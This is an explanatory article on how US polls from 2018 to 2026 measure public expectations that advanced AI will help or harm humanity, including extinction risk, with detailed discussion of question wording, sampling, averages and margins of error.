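# Public expectations of whether advanced AI will benefit or harm humanity, including the risk of extinction

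## What do surveys about advanced AI ask, and whom?

Since the second half of the 2010s, survey researchers have asked the public and AI scientists whether very capable AI will turn out well or badly for humanity and whether it might cause human extinction. The answers are easy to misread. In mid-September 2026, 17% of American adults told the London pollster Public First that it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

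Differences between the two polls could explain the gap between 17% and 73% without any change in opinion. Public First asked how great the risk was, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and people can reasonably be concerned about a small risk. The 17% chose the gravest answer available, whereas the 73% combines the top two of four answers. Public First also surveyed people online, while Quinnipiac surveyed them by telephone.

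### What counts as advanced AI

Many pollsters ask about "AI" or "future AI systems" without specifying how capable the AI is, so one respondent may picture a chatbot and another a machine that can outthink any government. Researchers who want all respondents to picture the same thing specify a level of capability, usually called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but two different levels are in use.

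The less demanding definition comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe for GovAI, a research group on the governance of AI. Under this definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines can do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human does each of them. Taken literally, this is quite a modest requirement. The median human cannot remove an appendix or land an airliner, so a machine could meet the definition and still be far worse at these tasks than surgeons and pilots are.

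*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round of the AI Impacts survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers and used the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Under this definition, HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. Both definitions exclude tasks such as jury service, where being human is part of the job.

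Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the difference in definitions explained why the public expected HLMI decades sooner than the experts did. They pointed to a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans gave similarly early dates under another definition. But that definition, a computer with the intelligence of an average human being, was also less demanding than the experts' definition, so the pilot cannot show how the public would have answered under the experts' one. Among researchers, small changes of wording have had large effects. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do all *tasks* by 2047, but an even chance that machines would be able to take over all *occupations*, which is nearly the same thing, only by 2116. Answers about good and bad outcomes may depend less on wording than answers about dates do. Still, a comparison between the public and the experts is flawed if it ignores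 the two definitions.

### Five ways of asking

The graded outcome question gives the broadest view. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to suppose that HLMI could one day exist and to say how positive or negative they expected its overall impact to be "on humanity in the long run". The answers, listed in full in GovAI's *Appendix B*, run from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", with "I don't know" at the end. Scoring the five outcomes from +2 to −2 and averaging them gives an outcome score, which makes it easy to compare groups and years.

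Because respondents must choose one answer, the question is a good guide to whether they lean towards hope or fear, but a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. Someone who sees an 80% chance of paradise and a 20% chance of extinction will probably choose the best outcome, so the results won't show the 20%. The worst category also includes disasters that many people would survive. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among the five outcomes rather than choose one, and 64% of them gave some probability to both the best and the worst. There is no reason to think the public's views are any simpler, even though a question that allows only one answer can't record them.

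Newspapers more often report a likelihood question with answers in words. In one poll that Android Central covered, Americans judged how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity", and the headline figure combined those who called it somewhat likely with those who called it very likely. People can answer such a question without any skill with probabilities, but their answers don't show what they took the words to mean. GovAI printed percentages beside the words in several of its 2018 questions, where "unlikely" meant a 5–20% chance. In a question that Grace and colleagues put to researchers, it meant 10–40%. If careful survey designers differ that much, respondents who see no percentages surely differ more. The statement about destroying humanity also has no date, so one respondent may be thinking of the next decade and another of the next thousand years.

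Surveys that ask for a numerical probability can still get very different answers. In June 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI "will lead to the extinction of humanity by the year 2100". AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, gives the median answer as 15%. Three months earlier, Public First had asked about extinction within the next hundred years, and the median was 1%. The longer period can't explain the lower median, because more time can only make extinction more likely. The answer format is a more likely explanation. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest, and people given a short list tend to assume that the middle is the normal answer. Rethink Priorities had also asked its respondents to judge a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which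 may have raised their estimates.

In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme case, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, almost a factor of a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw example odds of other improbable events gave far lower figures. A percentage from the public is therefore best read as a rough sign of how seriously people take the idea, and two percentages are comparable only if the surveys used the same format and asked about the same event. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and a respondent could think that fairly likely without expecting anyone to die.

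Questions about concern do not ask how likely an outcome is. For the March release of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's interviewers asked "How concerned are you about AI" and read out four answers, from very concerned to not concerned at all. The answers can show whether unease is common and, if the wording stays fixed, whether it is growing, but not why people are uneasy. As Grace and colleagues remark about their own concern questions, people may find a scenario worrying because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both, and the data cannot separate these reasons. It is also unclear how finely people distinguish one concern from another. In March, 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about AI in general. In its September poll, released under the same title, 38% were very concerned about human survival.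 The match may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if both questions measured much the same mood.

Finally, a pollster can ask which threat is most likely to cause human extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults which existential threats they thought most likely. This format ranks AI against other threats, such as nuclear war, but doesn't measure how likely people think each one is. A respondent who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 20% chance will name nuclear war, so the answer doesn't record the 10%, while a respondent who thinks every threat is negligible may still name AI. A threat can also rank low even when many people worry about it. In Public First's March 2023 poll, as summarized by AI Impacts, 56% of respondents worried about AI, but it ranked only sixth among the seven dangers listed.

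### Who answers

A poll of a thousand people can represent a country of hundreds of millions if the pollster draws them at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. This is called a probability sample. Quinnipiac has a computer dial random landline and mobile numbers, and live interviewers ask the questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, and Pew Research Center (2025) keep standing panels of people recruited at random and question them mostly online. Online surveys can miss people without internet access, so for years Pew gave panel members who lacked it a tablet and a data plan, and it now interviews some people by telephone.

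An opt-in panel is cheaper. People volunteer to take surveys, often for small rewards, and the pollster picks a group of volunteers that resembles the population. GovAI's *Appendix A* describes how the polling firm YouGov did this in 2018. It interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 whose gender, age, race and education best matched a model population built from census data.

YouGov then weighted the responses, as pollsters do with both kinds of sample. If young adults make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the respondents, each young respondent counts double. YouGov used the same four traits, plus region and vote in the 2016 presidential election. The weights changed the share choosing each answer to the graded outcome question by at most 0.8 percentage points.

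However, weighting can correct only for characteristics the pollster has measured, so a panel can have the right proportions of women, graduates and pensioners and still have too many programmers. Of GovAI's 2,000 respondents, 735 reported some experience with computer science or programming. That looks high for the adult population, which is a risk when people sign up to take surveys online. GovAI also found that people with such experience were more in favour of developing HLMI.

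Some surveys target a narrower group than all adults. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on 3,008 registered voters, a group that leaves out many adults. The AI Impacts survey went to everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and 15% of them replied. The survey drew no random sample from that group, so the concern is whether the researchers who replied think like those who did not.

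Survey results also depend on whether pollsters offer "don't know" as an answer and how they count people who have no opinion. GovAI offered "I don't know", and 18% chose it on the graded outcome question. Quinnipiac's interviewers read out only the four degrees of concern, and in March just 2% failed to choose one. HLMI is harder to have a view about, but people are also more likely to say "don't know" when it is offered. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes people with no opinion in its percentages. Leaving them out would have raised every other figure. For example, if 30% of all respondents expect harm and 20% are unsure, then 37.5% of those with an opinion expect harm. When calculating averages, GovAI gave undecided respondents the mean answer of everyone else, which doesn't change the average but makes the public look slightly more united than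 it is.

### Averages and margins of error

When people answer with a percentage, the choice of average can double the result. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few very high answers can raise it considerably. If five people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is 19.6%. Real answers are skewed in the same way. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while the mean was 9% because one researcher in ten gave 25% or more. The median describes a typical respondent's view, while the mean also reflects how high the most worried respondents' answers are, so neither is the single correct figure.

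Chance also plays a part in who ends up in a sample, and the margin of error measures how large a part. At the usual 95% level of confidence it is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(design effect)

where *p* is the share of people who gave some answer and *n* is the number of respondents. If a pollster drew sample after sample, about 95 in 100 of them would land within this distance of the figure for the whole population. Pollsters normally set *p* at 0.5, which gives the widest margin. The design effect is the price of weighting and of other departures from a simple random draw. When some people count double and others half, the sample carries less information than its size suggests, and a design effect of 1.67 means that 1,670 respondents are worth about 1,000 from a simple random sample.

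With no design effect, the margin of error for Public First's 2,064 respondents is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,064), or about 2.2 percentage points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center split its summer 2026 survey into two halves, and the June half had 652 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. The margin based on sample size alone is 3.8 points, and multiplying it by √1.67, or about 1.29, raises it to 5 points.

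| Poll | Respondents | Margin from sample size alone | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 | ±2.6 | ±3.3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 2026 half | 652 | ±3.8 | ±5.0 |
| Pew Research Center, US adults | 5,410 | ±1.3 | ±1.6 |

Public First's published margin of error equals the result of the basic formula for a random sample, so it seems to include no allowance for weighting, whereas the other three margins do. The published margins therefore overstate the precision of its poll relative to the others. If its respondents came from an opt-in panel, as in most online polls, the formula has no firm basis because the sample was not random.

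The margin of error for the difference between two polls is larger than for either poll alone, because both have sampling error. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Results from Annenberg's June and July halves, which have margins of 4.97 and 4.88 points, would have to differ by about 7 points before one could confidently rule out chance. These margins cover only sampling error, which cannot explain the gap between Public First's 1% and Rethink Priorities' 15%, since both came from samples of more than 2,000 people.

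## Do people expect advanced AI to be good or bad for humanity?

In almost every recent American poll, more people expect AI to be harmful than beneficial. But most of these polls cover AI in general and its effects on the country or the respondent's own life, and few cover very capable AI or humanity as a whole. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey is still the main evidence on whether people expect very capable AI to be good or bad for humanity.

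### The 2018 survey

YouGov carried out the survey between 6 and 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019. The survey asked respondents to rate the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028, according to GovAI.

About 34% expected harm and 27% expected benefit. The table lists every answer, with the number of points it contributes to the outcome score.

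| Answer | Share of respondents (%) | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| On balance good | 21 | +1 | +21 |
| More or less neutral | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 22 | −1 | −22 |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12 | −2 | −24 |
| Total for these five answers | 81 | | −15 |
| I don't know | 18 | none | |

Dividing the total points by the total share gives the average answer of those who had one:

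outcome score = −15 / 81 ≈ −0.19

Zhang and Dafoe report −0.17, and the difference is due to rounding. The more exact shares in GovAI's appendix (5.35, 21.28, 21.00, 22.38 and 11.66) give −13.72 / 81.67, or −0.168. Rounding lowered the share for the best outcome and raised the share for the worst, and both count double in the calculation.

On a scale from −2 to +2, this is a mild lean, about a sixth of the way from "more or less neutral" to "on balance bad". It probably isn't due to chance. The margin of error would be about 0.06 if the 1,649 people who chose one of the five outcomes were a random sample, but they came from an opt-in panel, so that figure is only a rough guide.

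More than twice as many people chose the worst outcome as chose the best, and that gap accounts for 12.6 of the 13.7 points by which negative answers outnumbered positive ones. The moderate answers were nearly even, with 21.28% choosing "on balance good" and 22.38% "on balance bad". The negative lean among Americans in 2018 therefore came mostly from a minority who feared catastrophe, rather than from mild pessimism across the public. The wording may have affected the result, because only the worst answer included an example, which was human extinction. That example could have attracted people who had films in mind, or put off people who expected a disaster that humanity would survive.

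Counting the undecided as neutral, instead of leaving them out, spreads the same −13.72 points over 99.92% of respondents and moves the score closer to zero, to −0.14 (−0.15 using the rounded shares). Neither treatment is clearly right, because "I don't know" isn't the same as expecting a neutral outcome, but the choice makes little difference. The overall score would reach zero only if the undecided averaged +0.75, which is close to "on balance good".

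Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether people supported developing HLMI, and 31% supported it, 27% opposed it, 29% took neither side and 12% did not know. More people supported it than opposed it, even though more expected it to do harm than good. Still, people who expected better outcomes tended to be more supportive, with a correlation of 0.69. Differences in expected outcome account statistically for about half of the differences in support (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

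A strong correlation is compatible with this apparent contradiction, because it measures whether more hopeful people are also more supportive, not whether hope and support are equally high. If everyone were one point more favourable to building HLMI than they were hopeful about it, the correlation would be perfect. Scoring the support answers from +2 to −2 gives an average of +0.01, which is almost exactly neutral and slightly above the outcome score. The survey had no question about reasons, but some people may want their own country to have a technology they expect to be harmful, or may be reluctant to oppose research.

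Respondents were more supportive of AI in general than of HLMI. After reading a short description of AI with some everyday applications, 41% supported its development and 22% opposed it. Average support for HLMI was 0.24 points lower on the five-point scale. People evidently distinguished between the AI they knew and a machine that could do almost every job, so a poll about "AI" is not a substitute for one about HLMI.

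The score of −0.17 reflects American opinion more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and intended to survey Europe, China and other countries. It is unclear whether anyone has since asked the general public the same question about HLMI, in the United States or elsewhere.

### What recent polls ask instead

Pollsters now mostly ask Americans to weigh AI's good effects against its bad ones, and the results depend heavily on whether respondents can choose an answer in between. When they can't, a little over half choose the negative answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their "day-to-day life", and 34% expected more good than harm. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 57% thought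 the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

In the most recent of these polls, conducted 9–13 October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

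Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 6–9 March 2026, 27% expected AI's effects on society to be equally positive and negative, 47% expected them to be entirely or mostly negative, and 16% entirely or mostly positive (YouGov, 2026). *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 52% of respondents to the Bentley University-Gallup survey in May 2026 said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39% said it does more harm and 9% more good.

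Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compared this question with four others. These answers are a weaker guide to expectations than answers to the other questions, because people can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to turn out well.

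The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next decade. Only 17% expected a positive impact, while 42% expected a negative one. In the table, "everyone else" covers middle answers, "don't know" and refusals.

| Poll in 2026 | Respondents | What they judged | Good (%) | Bad (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 42 | 57 | 1 |
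| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 1,000 registered voters | Whether benefits or costs are greater | 34 | 57 | 9 |
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September | Adults | Good or harm in own daily life | 34 | 53 | 13 |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Adults | Effects on society | 16 | 47 | 37 |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Excitement or concern | 9 | 52 | 39 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | Impact on the United States over a decade | 17 | 42 | 41 |
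| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more good or harm | 9 | 39 | 52 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the negative share falls by 18 points and the positive share by 33. This suggests that people who choose a middle answer lean towards the good side when they have to pick one. In March 2026, 55% of Quinnipiac's sample expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 11% had no opinion. For Gallup's respondents to match that result on Quinnipiac's question, the 52% in Gallup's middle would have had to split into 16 points for harm, 25 for good and 11 for no opinion. This split is only an illustration, because the questions differ in other ways too.

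The ratio of negative to positive answers varies too much between polls to be a reliable measure. Roser correctly notes that concern outnumbers excitement in Pew's survey by more than five to one, but in the ABC News poll the negative side leads by less than one and a half to one. Both figures could easily come from the same public. The difference in percentage points varies less, though it still ranges from 15 to 43. Roser's main finding was that the negative side led in all five polls he compared.

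He included only probability samples, because opt-in panels can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its result deserves more caution than Gallup's or Pew's. But it falls within the range of the others, and Quinnipiac also found a negative lean among people it reached by dialling random numbers. The way pollsters find respondents therefore can't explain why Americans look pessimistic.

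Most respondents probably take "harm" to mean something more ordinary than the end of humanity. In the October poll, ABC News found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. Hopes were weaker, and only 34% saw a big chance even of AI making everyday tasks easier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published in September, similarly describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs, but more pessimistic than optimistic.

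### Humanity, society and one's own life

People often rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October poll, which asked the same respondents both questions, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good. Strong feelings about its personal effect were still mostly negative, with 15% calling it extremely bad and 3% extremely good.

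Expectations about work show a similar pattern. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete. Both beliefs can be true, since AI could eliminate many jobs while most people keep theirs. But people may also find it easier to foresee job losses for others than for themselves.

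Optimism about oneself can't fully explain why people consider AI riskier for society than for individuals. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,519 adults about the risk to society and to the average American. Some 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 35% considered it so for the average American, even though neither question was about the respondents themselves. Perhaps respondents were thinking more of harms to institutions, such as false information in elections, than of harms to particular people.

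Not all polls, however, find that people are more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than on society. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and got answers about as negative as those ABC News and its partners got about society. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more people expected a negative than a positive impact over the next 20 years, both on society and on themselves. The tense of the question may matter, since someone can find a chatbot useful today and still expect to regret it later. ABC News and its partners asked whether AI *is* good or bad, whereas Quinnipiac and Pew asked what it *will* do.

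How journalists group the answers also affects what they conclude. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May–1 June 2026, 28% of 1,604 adult citizens expected AI to have a somewhat positive effect on their lives, 19% a somewhat negative one and 16% a very negative one. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) concludes from this that a plurality expects a positive effect. "Somewhat positive" was the most common single answer, but the two negative answers total 35%. YouGov's (2026) headline for the same poll, which calls Americans split on the matter, is the safer description.

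Expectations also differ widely by area of life. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 64% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education and 27% expected more good, but they divided almost evenly on health care, 45% to 43%. People's overall verdict on AI therefore depends partly on which area they think of first, and a pollster who has just asked about schools may get a gloomier answer than one who has just asked about hospitals.

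None of these questions concerns humanity in the long run. Annenberg's covers one country over ten years, and Pew's covers twenty years. A person could reasonably expect AI to destroy jobs for a decade and then cure most diseases, and would answer Annenberg's question negatively and Zhang and Dafoe's positively. Another could enjoy AI's conveniences now but expect disaster eventually. The recent polls show that Americans dislike where AI seems to be taking them in the near term, which makes long-term optimism less likely but doesn't rule it out.

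### Has opinion turned towards pessimism?

In April 2023, 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected the reverse. Three and a half years later, Quinnipiac's latest figures are 34% and 53%. Some of this difference comes from comparing two pollsters rather than from a change in opinion. Also in 2023, 40% of Gallup's respondents said that AI did more harm than good, even though they could have said that it did equal amounts of both.

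Repeated questions from a single pollster are better evidence. Three such series cover the period since 2023:

| Series | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Napolitan News Service, good / bad for America | 35% / 34% (June) | 48% / 28% (July), 41% / 40% (December) | |
| Quinnipiac University, more good / more harm in daily life | | 38% / 44% (April) | 34% / 55% (March), 34% / 53% (September) |

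The Quinnipiac polls give the strongest impression that opinion has shifted. The share of adults expecting more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 (1,562 respondents) and March 2026 (1,397 respondents). Sampling error can't account for a rise that large. The published margin of error for 2025, 2.5 points, matches the basic formula without a design effect. A design effect like that of March 2026 would raise it to about 3.1 points, and the margin for the difference between the two polls would then be about 4.5 points.

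The share expecting more good fell by 4 points, which is within that margin. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, offsetting most of the rise in the share expecting more harm. Quinnipiac surveyed different people each time, so the polls can't show whether undecided people became pessimists or whether some optimists became undecided as others made up their minds. Among those who had an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, and in September it was 61%.

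But the other two series suggest that Quinnipiac began polling when opinion of AI was unusually favourable. Gallup's figure fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, then rose by 8, almost back to where it started. The Napolitan News Service (2025) asked samples of 1,000 registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. The two sides were level in June 2023, the favourable side led by 20 points in July 2025, and the sides were level again by that December. The two pollsters found a similar pattern with different questions and kinds of respondents, so the improvement and its disappearance were probably real. If Quinnipiac had first asked its question in 2023, its rise might have looked more like a return to normal.

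The Napolitan series is also the least negative of the three, possibly because of its wording. A named product that people use for recipes and homework is less alarming than "AI", which also covers weapons and surveillance.

The change is larger over a longer period. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% of Americans expected AI to have a very or mostly positive impact on how people work and live over the next ten years, and 23% expected a negative one. Those shares add up to 100%, so they leave no neutral group. The October 2026 poll also had almost no neutral answers, and 42% called AI good for society. The two questions differ, but wording would need to have a very large effect to explain a 35-point gap.

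Pew's long-running series also shows concern growing relative to excitement. In November 2021, according to Roser, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, compared with more than five to one in June 2026. But Pew changed its wording between these surveys. The 2021 version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech and pictures as examples, which may have made AI sound less threatening than it does now. These two surveys also can't show when the ratio changed.

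The series suggests that Americans became much more negative about AI between 2018 and 2023, softened somewhat by mid-2025 and then hardened again by early 2026. There is no good evidence that their views have worsened steadily since 2023. The balance between expected benefit and harm shifted little during 2026, as Quinnipiac's March and September results are almost identical. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, reports growing concern. Both findings can be true, because concern can deepen among people who already expected more harm than good, and a question about the balance would not detect that.

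Other apparent trends come from changes in the questions asked. In May 2026, 51% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Both shares were higher than YouGov's March figures of 47% and 16%, but the March question offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, while the May question asked about optimism and pessimism.

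It is not known whether expectations about HLMI have also fallen. If they fell with opinion of AI in general, the outcome score would now be lower than −0.17. But in 2018 Americans supported AI in general by almost two to one while leaning towards expecting a bad outcome from HLMI, so the fall since then may have been mostly in their opinion of the AI they already use.

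## How many people think AI is likely to end humanity?

Depending on the poll, 9%, 22%, 27%, 44%, 53% or 63% of Americans see a serious chance that AI will end humanity. All six figures could be accurate, because the pollsters asked about different events over different periods and offered different answer choices.

The highest figure comes from a Public First poll of Americans for the news site Politico in September 2026. Besides the 17% who chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "significant" and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives the same total of 22% for a very small risk or none. That leaves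 about 15% who gave no answer.

The two lowest figures come from a Rethink Priorities survey in April 2023. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimates that 9% of US adults thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

The other three polls fall in between. Jain reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll by the American magazine The Argument. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of adult citizens thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. When YouGov asked a similar question for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

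| Poll | Respondents | What they judged | Time frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | None reported | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | None reported | 27% likely |
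| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity | None | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | Percentage chance of extinction from AI | By 2100 | Mean 26%, median 15% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Whether AI will cause human extinction | 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Whether AI will cause human extinction | 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
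| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Whether AI will end the human race | None | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
| Public First, March 2023 | More than 2,000 adults | Chance of extinction from AI, from six options | 100 years | Median 1% |

Rethink Priorities later summarized its April survey as finding that 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely", but didn't give the time frame. The figure probably refers to the next ten years rather than the next fifty. If 66% had given that answer about the next fifty years, at most 12% could have answered "slightly likely", little more than half the share who chose a stronger answer. For ten years, up to 25% could have answered "slightly likely". The 66% figure is therefore weak evidence about what people expect in the long run.

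### Answers in percentages

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of people to give the likelihood that AI would end humanity as a number instead of a word. It recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to estimate how all American adults would have answered. The model predicts answers for groups defined by traits such as age, education and state, and weights each prediction by the group's share of the adult population.

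*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) reports that Americans put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 26% on average. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. Summaries of the survey can therefore give very different impressions, depending on whether they cite the average or the most common answer.

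The gap between the mean and the median shows how high the upper answers were. Half of the answers were 15% or lower, so that half averaged at most 15%. For everyone together to average 26%, the other half must have averaged at least 37%:

26 = ½ × 15 + ½ × 37

Many people in the lower half said 0% or 1%, so that half's average was probably nearer 5%, which would put the upper half's average at about 47%. Public estimates were spread out rather than clustered around 15% or 26%, with many people all but dismissing the idea and many others giving it a roughly even chance.

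These invented answers from 20 people have roughly the same shape:

| Answer | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers add up to 519, so the mean is 519/20, or about 26%. The median is 15%, because the tenth and eleventh answers, ranked from lowest to highest, are both 15%. The six people who answer 50% or more are less than a third of the group, but their answers account for 380 of the 519 points, or nearly three quarters of the total.

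Three of those six answer exactly 50%, and it is hard to know what they mean. One may have weighed the arguments and found them evenly balanced, while another may just mean that it could go either way and they have no idea, especially if the survey demands a number and offers no "don't know". A few people who choose 50% for the second reason can noticeably shift both the mean and the median. Without the three 50% answers, the mean of the invented group falls from 26% to 22%, and its median falls from 15% to 10%.

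Round numbers also make it hard to tell how small the lowest estimates are. If people answer in whole percentages, someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to choose between 0% and 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. This barely affects the averages. Changing all four of the 1% answers in the invented group to one in a million would lower its mean by 0.2 points and leave its median unchanged. Many of the 1% answers in Rethink Priorities' survey may have meant "very unlikely", and might have been far lower if respondents had first seen example odds, as in the experiment by Karger and colleagues.

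Jamie E and Moss warn against reading the percentages too precisely, since people who give a probability may not understand what it implies. The survey is good evidence that opinions varied widely and that low estimates were common, but much weaker evidence that the typical American saw a 15% chance rather than, say, 5%.

### Risk and likelihood

Public First asked about a risk, whereas The Argument reported how many people thought extinction likely. A person can consistently consider something both a significant risk and unlikely. For example, a surgeon may call a 5% chance of a serious complication a significant risk, but the patient would be surprised to hear it described as likely.

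The 20 invented people show how much this could matter. Suppose that each of them calls anything from 5% upwards at least a moderate risk, anything from 15% upwards at least somewhat likely, and only an even chance or better simply "likely". Then the same answers produce three different headlines:

| Description | Assumed starting point | Invented group | Closest real poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk | 5% | 13 of 20, or 65% | Public First, 63% |
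| At least somewhat likely | 15% | 11 of 20, or 55% | Yahoo/YouGov, 53% |
| Likely | 50% | 6 of 20, or 30% | The Argument, 27% |

The starting points and the answers are both invented, and the starting points were chosen to fit, so the match is not evidence of what Americans believe. It does show that the same opinions could produce both 63% and 27%. The gap alone is no reason to think that one of the polls is wrong or that opinion shifted between June and September.

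People can consider the risk of extinction significant without thinking extinction is likely. In the week of Public First's poll, two Anthropic employees said there was a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years, according to Sputnik. An American who believed them could have told Public First that the risk was significant, but should have said no if asked whether extinction within ten years was likely.

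### The answers on offer

Public First offered five answers, from no risk to "almost certain", with "moderate" in the middle. The widely reported 63% includes everyone who chose "moderate". The two higher answers total 37%, and the two lower ones total 22%.

Rethink Priorities offered one answer for "not at all likely", followed by "slightly", "moderately" and "highly" likely and at least one stronger answer. "Not at all likely" was the most popular answer, although so many degrees of likelihood might have been expected to draw people towards the middle of the scale and produce high figures. The figures may have been low because people with a small but real worry could choose "slightly likely", which Elsey and Moss did not count in the 9% and the 22%. When "somewhat likely" is the mildest way to say that something might well happen, some of the same people will choose it, and a pollster who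 adds up the top two answers will count them among those who expect disaster.

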